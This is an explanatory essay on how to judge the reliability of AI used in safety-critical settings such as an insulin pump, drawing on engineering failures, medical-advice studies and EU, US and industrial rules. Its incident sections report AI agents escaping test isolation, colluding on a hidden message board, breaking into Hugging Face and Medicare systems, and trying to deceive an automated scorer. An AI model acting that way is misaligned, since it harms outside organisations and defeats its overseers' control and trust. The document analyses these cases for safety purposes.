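The hospital might try to measure this share. By the rule of three, it would need to see the limiter stop 3,000 of the model's own errors, without missing any, to show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. A model that errs once in 100 settings would have to set about 300,000 rates to make that many errors, which is as many trials as testing the whole system directly would take. Butler and Finelli make the general point that anyone who can't assume two parts fail independently has to measure how often they fail together, which requires the testing that the second part was meant to avoid.

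Littlewood and Strigini also describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A patient with kidney failure and an unusual diet might similarly confuse the model, a second model that checks it, and a tired nurse. Later experiments found that using different versions does improve reliability, though by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

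A safeguard shares fewer causes of failure with the model if it does a simpler job with different information. A limiter that only compares the rate with 10 units an hour is no more likely to fail with a difficult patient than with an easy one. It can also work in hardware that the model can't change. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, by contrast, relied on software for protection that earlier machines had provided with mechanical interlocks. But a simple limit can't catch an ordinary dose that is wrong for a particular patient, so the hospital also needs the glucose alarm or the nurse.

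AI companies often call their protections "guardrails", a word that covers anything from a fixed limit to a second language model that reads the first one's output. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) questions whether this view of risk control is too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific methods. A hospital using a model has to ask what could make each guardrail fail at the same moment as the model.

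### How AI models perform against these figures

The best-known measurements of how well AI models complete long tasks use far lower standards of reliability. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They measured a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was about an hour and the 80% horizon about 15 minutes.

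Horizons have since grown very fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

These figures are impressive, but even SIL 1 requires success on at least 90% of demands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons allow a rough estimate of the task lengths at which it could meet higher standards. Its odds of success were 1 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on 15-minute tasks, so they halved each time the task length doubled. If that pattern continued, the model would fail only once in 10,000 attempts on tasks that take a person about a third of a second. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success and the same pattern would reach that standard on tasks of about six seconds.

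The last two figures are too uncertain to take literally. The pattern may not continue that far, and even a perfect score on 300 tasks would only show a failure rate below 1%. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and failing them harms nobody. The estimate does show why a model can do a day's programming and still be unfit to set a dose unattended. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and ask for another attempt, but nobody can remove the insulin once the pump has delivered it.

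Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how people make medical decisions with a model's help. Nature Medicine published the Oxford-led study in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

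When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

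The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer models would probably score better by themselves, so the study is poor evidence of what current models know. Nature Asia (2026) reports the study's conclusion that "current" models are not ready for direct patient care, but the models tested were nearly two years old when the study appeared.

The study's findings about testing may last longer. The models usually did better on medical exam questions than with real people, and the two results were largely unrelated. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients got better results than the real participants and only weakly predicted where people would have trouble. A hospital that tested its pump with exam questions or simulated nurses could likewise overestimate how well it would work with real nurses.

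The study also gives reason for caution about counting a person as a safeguard. The models suggested an average of about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were shorter, but only 39% of the conditions were correct, which suggests that people had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Some had little chance of noticing an error. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, and a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Trained nurses should do better than members of the public, but a hospital that includes a nurse's check of the rate in its calculation needs to measure how many errors nurses catch.

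All these tests measure whether a model does its task well. A model with tools can also do things that nobody asked for, such as changing the limiter's settings, which would invalidate the safeguard calculation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models stay within their assigned work. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted against targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

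The institute ran these tests with some of OpenAI's protections switched off, in a setting chosen to reveal such behaviour, so the figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. A model would also have far fewer opportunities to stray at a pump. Still, the more capable model strayed more often, so the hospital can't assume that a more capable model will keep to its task more reliably. The hospital should deny the model access to the limiter, whatever its record.

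OpenAI has since held back a model for a related reason. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision supports assessing general models before anyone chooses a use for them, but it doesn't give a hospital a figure for its own calculation.

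### Who sets the threshold

The calculations so far assume a target, and choosing one means deciding how many people may be harmed. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over this decision and weakened thresholds that other industries established long ago. They describe the approach of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the accepted risks of daily life, and a design target 10,000 times lower. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept.

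Khlaaf and Myers West write that AI companies' safety frameworks make claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the words or giving a probability. In their view, developers then use talk of an arms race with China to justify using models whose failure rates would be unacceptable in any other safety-critical system. Their main concern is military AI. The engineer Missy Cummings has gone further and proposed prohibiting generative AI from controlling weapons.

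They have good evidence that these frameworks lack figures that anyone could check. It is less clear that developers have lowered an existing threshold, because the targets in IEC 61508 and aviation apply to particular functions and nobody had set one for a general model. Established industries have also been less strict about software than the comparison implies. Aviation, for example, excludes software faults from its 10⁻⁹ target. Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

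Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger argument about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion in 2011. They wrote that if nobody can show that a system meets a strict target, society could set a less strict one for the system's early years, but should treat that as a political decision. They added that engineers should not overstate the evidence to make the system appear to meet the original target.

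The main reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that a model's errors should be compared with human errors. Nurses also set wrong rates, and no nurse has a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a model makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the people it replaces, a hospital that rejects it for missing an engineering target will harm more patients. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that surgeons fail quite often, so a moderately reliable surgical robot might reduce the risk, partly by making possible operations that a human surgeon could not perform.

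Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold. They argue that AI systems fail in different and unpredictable ways, and that safety concerns the harm a system causes, whether or not it does a job that people used to do. The first point is a good reason not to rely on averages. Suppose nurses and the model each set a hazardous rate once in every 1,000 times. The nurses' errors will mostly be scattered over different nights and patients, but the model may make all its errors on one night, in every hospital that has just bought the same glucose meter. The average is the same, but the hospitals may not have enough staff to treat everyone in time when the errors happen together.

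Neither point makes the human error rate irrelevant. A rule that ignores it could let patients die who would have survived with the model. The better objection is that people often compare the wrong things. In the hospital's existing routine, a second nurse checks the first one's calculation. If one nurse makes a hazardous error once in 200 settings and her colleague catches 99 out of 100 of these, the pair lets through one in 20,000. A model that makes such an error once in 1,000 settings has a fifth of the single nurse's error rate, but if it works alone, its rate is 20 times that of the two nurses together.

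The comparison would change in a clinic that has no nurse on duty at night and would otherwise leave the pump at the same rate until morning. There, a model that falls far short of SIL 1 could still prevent deaths. The clinic would have to show this for its own patients, and it would still do better to fit a limiter and an alarm than to let the model work alone.

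## What accidents and incidents show

A hospital can set a reliability target for its insulin pump and still encounter a kind of failure that nobody included in the calculation. Accident reports are the main record of such failures.

Investigators can describe a failed system in at least three ways. If they treat it as a tool, they look at the person who used it and ask whether better training would have helped. If they treat it as a component, they look at how engineers built it and what the larger system relied on it to do. If they treat it as an agent, they ask what goal it was pursuing. The same failure may fit more than one description, but each points to a different repair.

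### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses. Some patients died and others were seriously injured.

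The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. The strong beam was dangerous without the target in its path. In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. Two parts of the program were running at once, and only one of them registered the change. The machine therefore moved the target out of the way but kept the strong beam. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the relative timing of the two processes.

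An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same error. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, separate circuits and mechanical devices that blocked the beam if the machine's settings did not match. Because of these interlocks, the error usually only blew a fuse. The manufacturer relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25, so the same error could kill patients.

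Years of safe treatment on the older Therac-20 were evidence about its software and interlocks together, but were easy to misread as strong evidence about the software alone. A hospital would make the same mistake if it ran an insulin pump with a limiter for a year and then removed the limiter because no patient had been harmed.

Describing the Therac-25 as a tool puts the blame on an operator who typed quickly and corrected a typing mistake. Training every operator to type slowly would have provided little protection. Describing it as an agent adds nothing, because no goal explains why half the program failed to register a keystroke. The component description explains the accidents best, as long as it includes the missing interlocks as well as the faulty code.

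The Therac-25 accidents also show why correcting one fault at a time was not enough. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch, modified the machines and claimed they were now at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner report that the machine in Yakima, Washington, received this modification in September 1985 and injured a patient that December. An interlock independent of the software could have stopped overdoses whose causes nobody had yet found.

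In a later article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. A cut-off switch on the insulin pump would not be independent if the language model's computer had to trigger it.

### Ariane 5 flight 501: a backup with the same fault

Reused software also destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into its flight sequence, at a height of about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded, according to the official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

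The rocket steered using an inertial reference system, which calculates position and movement from its own sensors. Engineers had reused the system's software from the smaller Ariane 4. One function aligned the system before launch and served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a timing requirement left over from Ariane 4.

This function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed. BTW Media explains that the software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only represent whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4's path the value had always stayed within that range, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster and the value became too large. The programmers had protected comparable conversions against this error, but not this one. When the conversion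 failed, the unit shut itself down, as its specification required.

The rocket carried a backup unit, but it was identical, ran the same software and received almost the same data, so it had already failed less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message from the first unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side. The European Space Agency (ESA, 1996) noted that the self-destruct system then worked correctly.

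The Inquiry Board found that the decision to shut down the unit came from a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. An identical spare helps against those, but not against a systematic failure like this one.

The rocket's steering system was an agent in the textbook sense, and it moved the nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist. Describing the system as an agent explains the last few seconds but not why the data were false. Describing the rocket as a tool explains little, because nobody was using it as one when it failed.

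The component description explains the whole sequence. Engineers reused a part without checking an assumption about the rocket it would fly in. BTW Media reports that the engineers had also left Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and that the main tests of the control system used simulated outputs instead of real units. Several ordinary measures might have saved the rocket, such as limiting the converted value, stopping the alignment function at lift-off, or testing the real unit against Ariane 5's flight path.

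### Hugging Face: blocking one route was not enough

In July 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records and published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In both accounts, "agent" means a single run of a model with tools.

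OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to extract a secret code from a target program by using one specified weakness. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

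The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's internal messaging system. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports that its products and customer data were unaffected.

Wijk and colleagues concluded, mostly from the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, that the models' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. But many agents already had the right code, which they had obtained by a forbidden shortcut. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got the code, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. By OpenAI's account, the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

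Describing these events component by component produces a list of security holes. The list is accurate, and each hole needed closing, but it doesn't explain why the agents used the holes or what they would do once engineers had closed them. In early July, heavy use by agents crashed a shared software store that also held an earlier message board. OpenAI removed a known weakness and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents in new runs had found another way to post messages there. From the list alone, an engineer might have thought the problem was solved. Asking what the agents were trying to achieve would have led the engineer to expect them to look for another route, because the tasks they couldn't solve hadn't changed.

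The pattern of activity also supports a goal-based description. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. This would be expected if agents looked for help because they could not get a passing score by permitted means. The goal of getting a passing score also explains why agents continued for days after they had the right code.

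The evidence for a goal is that the agents kept changing their methods in ways that served the same end, not that one of them wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board. The description therefore doesn't require ascribing feelings to the software. It is also compatible with the engineers' idea of a systematic failure. OpenAI found that during one training run, the model increasingly probed off-limits parts of its surroundings, and that training then reinforced this behaviour.

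But it is hard to say whose goal it was. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for others, which they would have had no reason to do if each wanted only to pass its own task. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to go beyond its task, then continued after a different agent posted "GO". In the investment experiment, text from another model had also redirected some of the models. The goal in an agent's instructions is therefore only a starting point for predicting its behaviour.

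The instructions did not prevent the attack. They allowed each agent to use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length while working around it. Stronger barriers would have helped, since thousands of supposedly separate agents could reach one another through a single shared service. The goal-based description suggests a different measure, which is to reward a model in training when it reports that a task is impossible and stops. OpenAI has also adopted this measure.

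OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident. OpenAI also says that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make such behaviour over 100 times less likely. If each agent had acted separately, a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough to cause serious damage, because one agent started the message board that all the others joined.

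People also missed chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One team had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand their significance. Describing the models as tools is useful here because it directs attention to the company that ran them without its usual safeguards.

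### The Medicare portal: who answered for the agent

A month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending for an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then read non-public statistics and parts of the program's files on the Medicare site. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

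The agent's goal explains this sequence well, but the Australian dispute was mostly about what people did afterwards. Government documents tabled in parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
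| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October why the company had chosen that inbox. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says that people at the company "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. In effect, they reported a fault in someone else's website. That was accurate, because the portal had a weakness that the agent could use without a password, but it left out the more important fact that OpenAI's own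 system had broken in. A company whose system breaks into a website owes the owner a direct explanation, unlike a stranger who happens to notice a flaw.

The government used much more personal language. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a release by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, about "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" government websites. The FAA worries that such language makes software look responsible for its actions, but Albanese and his ministers still blamed OpenAI. Unlike Air Canada, which had tried to blame its chatbot, OpenAI did not try to blame the agent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon opened with an apology and said, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." This is only one case, and blame was easy to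 assign because OpenAI had identified itself as the owner.

So far, OpenAI has responded to the breach with apologies and new procedures. It now monitors models in real time during training, and it alerted New South Wales to a later intrusion within 48 hours. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also says the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question.

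Official inquiries have not settled much in public. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident but withheld the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations ask officials to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents but create no new duty. Some headlines nevertheless announced mandatory reporting. The review also proposed considering a new offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their AI models, which would again put the duty on the developer, not the agent. The parliamentary committee that questioned Kwon appears not to have published its own findings by the end of November.

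### The limits of case reports

Investigators write reports about systems that fail, so a collection of reports contains almost nothing about similar systems that worked. No one can calculate a failure rate from the six Therac-25 accidents without knowing how many treatments the 11 machines gave. There may also have been more than six accidents, because in Yakima and in an earlier case, people did not accept that the machine had malfunctioned until they understood later accidents. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete.

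The number of known AI incidents also depends on who looks for them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. The company found it while reviewing billions of training and test runs, and it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The tiny incident rate these figures imply isn't useful, because the review was still going on and many of the runs may have had no opportunity to reach an outside website. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no breaches of Australian government sites. That could mean its models behave better, they had fewer opportunities, or the search missed something.

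Famous accidents can also be untypical. The Therac-25 is a standard example of a programming error, but Leveson and Turner consider it fairly unusual for that reason. They say most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation nobody planned for. Ariane 5 is closer to that pattern. A hospital that learned only from the Therac-25 might check its pump's code carefully but not consider what happens when a patient's feeding stops.

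OpenAI and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack decided together which questions the investigation could examine. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say it removed almost nothing important to their conclusions. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. Their account of the motive is the best available, but it is less certain than the number of messages.

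Finally, people can describe the same case in several well-supported ways. The Ariane Inquiry Board attributed the loss to errors in the specification and design of the inertial system's software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treats it as a case in system engineering, which puts more weight on how the requirements for the whole rocket were set. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warnings and poor governance, whereas CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's view that alignment failed as much as security did. These accounts can all be true, because removing any one of several causes might have prevented the harm. Usually nobody can repeat an accident with one cause removed to see how much it mattered. The Therac-25 comes closest to an exception, because hospitals had already been using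 the Therac-20, which had the same error but also had interlocks.

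## What laws, regulators and standards allow

Regulators have to decide which systems need checking before an accident happens. They could base this on whether a system is called an "agent", what its maker intends it to be used for, how severe a failure would be, or whether a person or safeguard can stop it. The label makes no difference under the main European and American rules, just as the FAA accepts autopilots without treating them as crew members. Most of these rules start from intended use, but they differ on how much weight to give human supervision.

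### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts some of its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, roughly the companies that develop them. Before selling a system, providers must manage its risks, document its design and make human oversight possible.

A system's class depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Regulators can find this purpose in the instructions, technical documents and advertisements, so a company can't advertise a system for one use and tell officials it is meant for another.

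The EU AI Act defines general-purpose models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. Both definitions depend on what the software can do, whereas the engineers who object to general-purpose agents mostly use the term to describe what the maker offers the software for.

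The Act uses "stand-alone" for high-risk systems that are neither regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, nor safety components of them. A program that ranks job applicants is stand-alone in this sense even if a manager reviews every ranking. The Act requires human oversight for every high-risk system, so the word doesn't mean that nobody can stop the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, explain how officials read these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

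A system is high-risk if it has a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that an outside body has to check before sale. According to a European Commission draft, software counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The draft gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a bigger bill.

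The second test resembles how engineers reason about hazards. A company that sold the linked insulin pump and language model in Europe could not avoid the test by calling the model an "efficiency tool", because a wrong insulin rate endangers the patient. European medical-device rules also put closed-loop systems, which use their own measurements to decide treatment, in the highest risk class. An outside body would have to check the product.

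For the listed uses, adding human review does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Suppose the hospital uses a general chatbot to rank applicants for nursing jobs, and a manager approves the rankings. The European Commission reasons that the approval doesn't change what the chatbot is for, so the system remains high-risk. Human involvement can help a provider show that a system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which may exempt it.

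The same draft applies this reasoning to agents. If one agent summarises the applications, a second scores them and a third drafts the rejections, regulators should treat the three as a single system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces. The passage mentions "agentic AI systems", but the result would be the same for three ordinary programs.

### When a general system meets a high-risk use

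Under the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if its maker presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude them. A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules just by offering its chatbot for no particular use. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show recruiters using the product.

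If the maker does clearly exclude recruitment everywhere, and the hospital ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway, the hospital may become the provider in law because it has changed the system's purpose. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a commentary from the legal blog Data Protection Report, applies this to organisations that use general tools for a high-risk purpose and to those that build an agent to sift CVs. The wording of an advertisement could therefore determine whether the maker or the hospital must produce the risk assessment.

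Neither the developer of a general model nor a hospital that uses it on nursing applicants is well placed to make sure that the training data represent them. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the problem to product-safety law, which assumes that a maker knows what a product is for. For example, a synthetic fabric used to reinforce ground has to meet one European standard for roads and another for dams, and the maker can choose the standard before designing the fabric. The developer of a general model trains it before anyone has decided to use it on nursing applicants. The hospital knows who the applicants are, but usually can't see the training data and may lack the skill to adapt the model.

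Boine and Rolnick expected organisations to ignore the rules, avoid general models for high-risk uses, or do the expensive work of adapting them. They thought small public bodies were unlikely to manage that work. They were writing about a June 2023 draft. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. This helps, but it doesn't show how accurately the model ranks the hospital's own applicants.

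The Council of the EU, which represents national governments in EU law-making, suggested in 2021 that general-purpose systems be treated as having no intended purpose. The 2026 draft takes nearly the opposite position. This closes a loophole but gives developers no way to test a model for every listed use at once. In practice, they must either exclude those uses convincingly or assess them one by one, as Khlaaf recommends.

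Boine and Rolnick also object to the idea that harm depends only on where people use a system. Researchers once reversed the goal of a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules, and it proposed 40,000. The final Act partly addresses this objection with separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, however customers use the models. When officials decide whether other models belong in this group, they may consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

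The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and postponed them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses (originally August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (originally August 2027).

### Medical devices

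Medical device law relied on intended use long before language models existed. Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. EU law also requires that the manufacturer intend a medical purpose. A spreadsheet doesn't become a medical device because a nurse uses a formula in it to work out a dose, but the same formula sold as an insulin calculator probably is one.

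Regulators let software change an insulin rate without human approval each time. In December 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Control-IQ, an algorithm that adjusts the insulin from a wearable pump based on glucose sensor readings, for people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 and over. The FDA extended the authorisation to children from the age of six the following year. Patients can see alarms and stop the pump, so this is not quite standalone use. Still, it shows that regulators will accept a great deal of autonomy when the software has a specific job and there is evidence for its use in specific groups of patients.

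A human's presence matters more for software that only gives advice. In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinician-support software from device regulation. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that displayed an insulin rate with no explanation would fail this condition. A language model could write an explanation, but it might not describe how the model arrived at the number, and a nurse with only a few seconds couldn't check it. Programs that advise patients directly don't qualify for the exemption.

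The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice to clinicians. Its rules put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least the second of four risk classes, so an outside body normally has to check it.

These rules fit general chatbots poorly. Neither US nor EU law has a separate device category for them, so whether one counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, said in 2023 that a language model developed or adapted for medical purposes is likely to be a medical device, but a general model is unlikely to be one if its developer makes no medical claims. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

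A disclaimer doesn't change the answers a model gives. Gary Weissman and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 that the general models GPT-4 and Llama 3 readily gave advice that would make a dedicated program a medical device. Members of the public in Bean's experiment used general models for this kind of advice when they had to choose between staying at home and calling an ambulance.

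The FDA could look past a disclaimer without a new law, because it can already take a product's design and the circumstances of its sale as evidence of what it is for. The strongest defence of the present rule is that if regulators treated every product that answers questions as a medical device, search engines and encyclopedias would need approval too. But a maker who designs a product around people's health records knows more about its use than an encyclopedia's publisher does.

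### Industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as the gates of a dam or the valves of a chemical plant. In December 2025, nine security agencies from the United States and six allied countries, led by the American agency CISA, published joint advice on using AI with it. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

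The main reason is reliability. A language model can invent a plausible reading or instruction, and an operator may act on it. Engineers usually build some randomness into a model's output, and nobody can easily trace why it gave a particular answer, so faults are hard to correct. A model may also respond too slowly for the equipment, or become less accurate as the plant changes. False alarms are dangerous too, because they distract people from real ones.

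"Almost certainly" leaves room for an exception, but the agencies do not describe one. They accept language models for other work, typically analysing plant data exported to business networks. They also accept some learned models much closer to the machinery, such as the small predictive models that already run inside local controllers to spot abnormal readings or help keep equipment in a known safe state. The warning therefore depends on both the kind of AI and the decision it makes.

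In the agencies' worked example, a model predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. They warn that staff may replace parts too early. A worse risk, which they don't mention, is that the model misses a failure and staff cancel an inspection because they trust it. Still, the model's task is narrow enough to test, and a person decides what to do with each prediction.

For AI that controls equipment directly, the agencies recommend keeping a human in the loop who can intervene before an action takes effect. They admit that a problem can escalate before the operator notices, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. So they ask for a failsafe that returns control to ordinary automation or manual operation. For the insulin pump, a fixed formula with conservative limits could take over whenever the model's rates left a safe range.

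The agencies' advice is voluntary and was not written for hospitals. It leaves each operator to decide how unreliable an AI system must become before the failsafe takes over. IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions, but the agencies set none, which makes their warning harder to enforce.

### Weapons

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings proposes banning any use of generative AI, including language models, to control, direct, guide or govern a weapon. She would lift the ban only when researchers can predict "hallucinations" (fabricated outputs) and developers have realistic places to test their systems.

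Cummings starts her argument from four levels of reasoning: skill, rules, knowledge and expertise. A drone needs skill to stay balanced in the air and rules to follow a route, and ordinary software already handles both well. It needs knowledge when no rule fits the situation, and expertise when almost everything is uncertain. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi factory with a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk plant. American officials said it made biological weapons, and people still dispute what it was. Someone deciding whether to attack would have had little time to consider the factory's history, whether the sign was a trick, and much else. Cummings argues that generative AI can't reason at the level of expertise, and that its fabrications add to the uncertainty, which is already too great.

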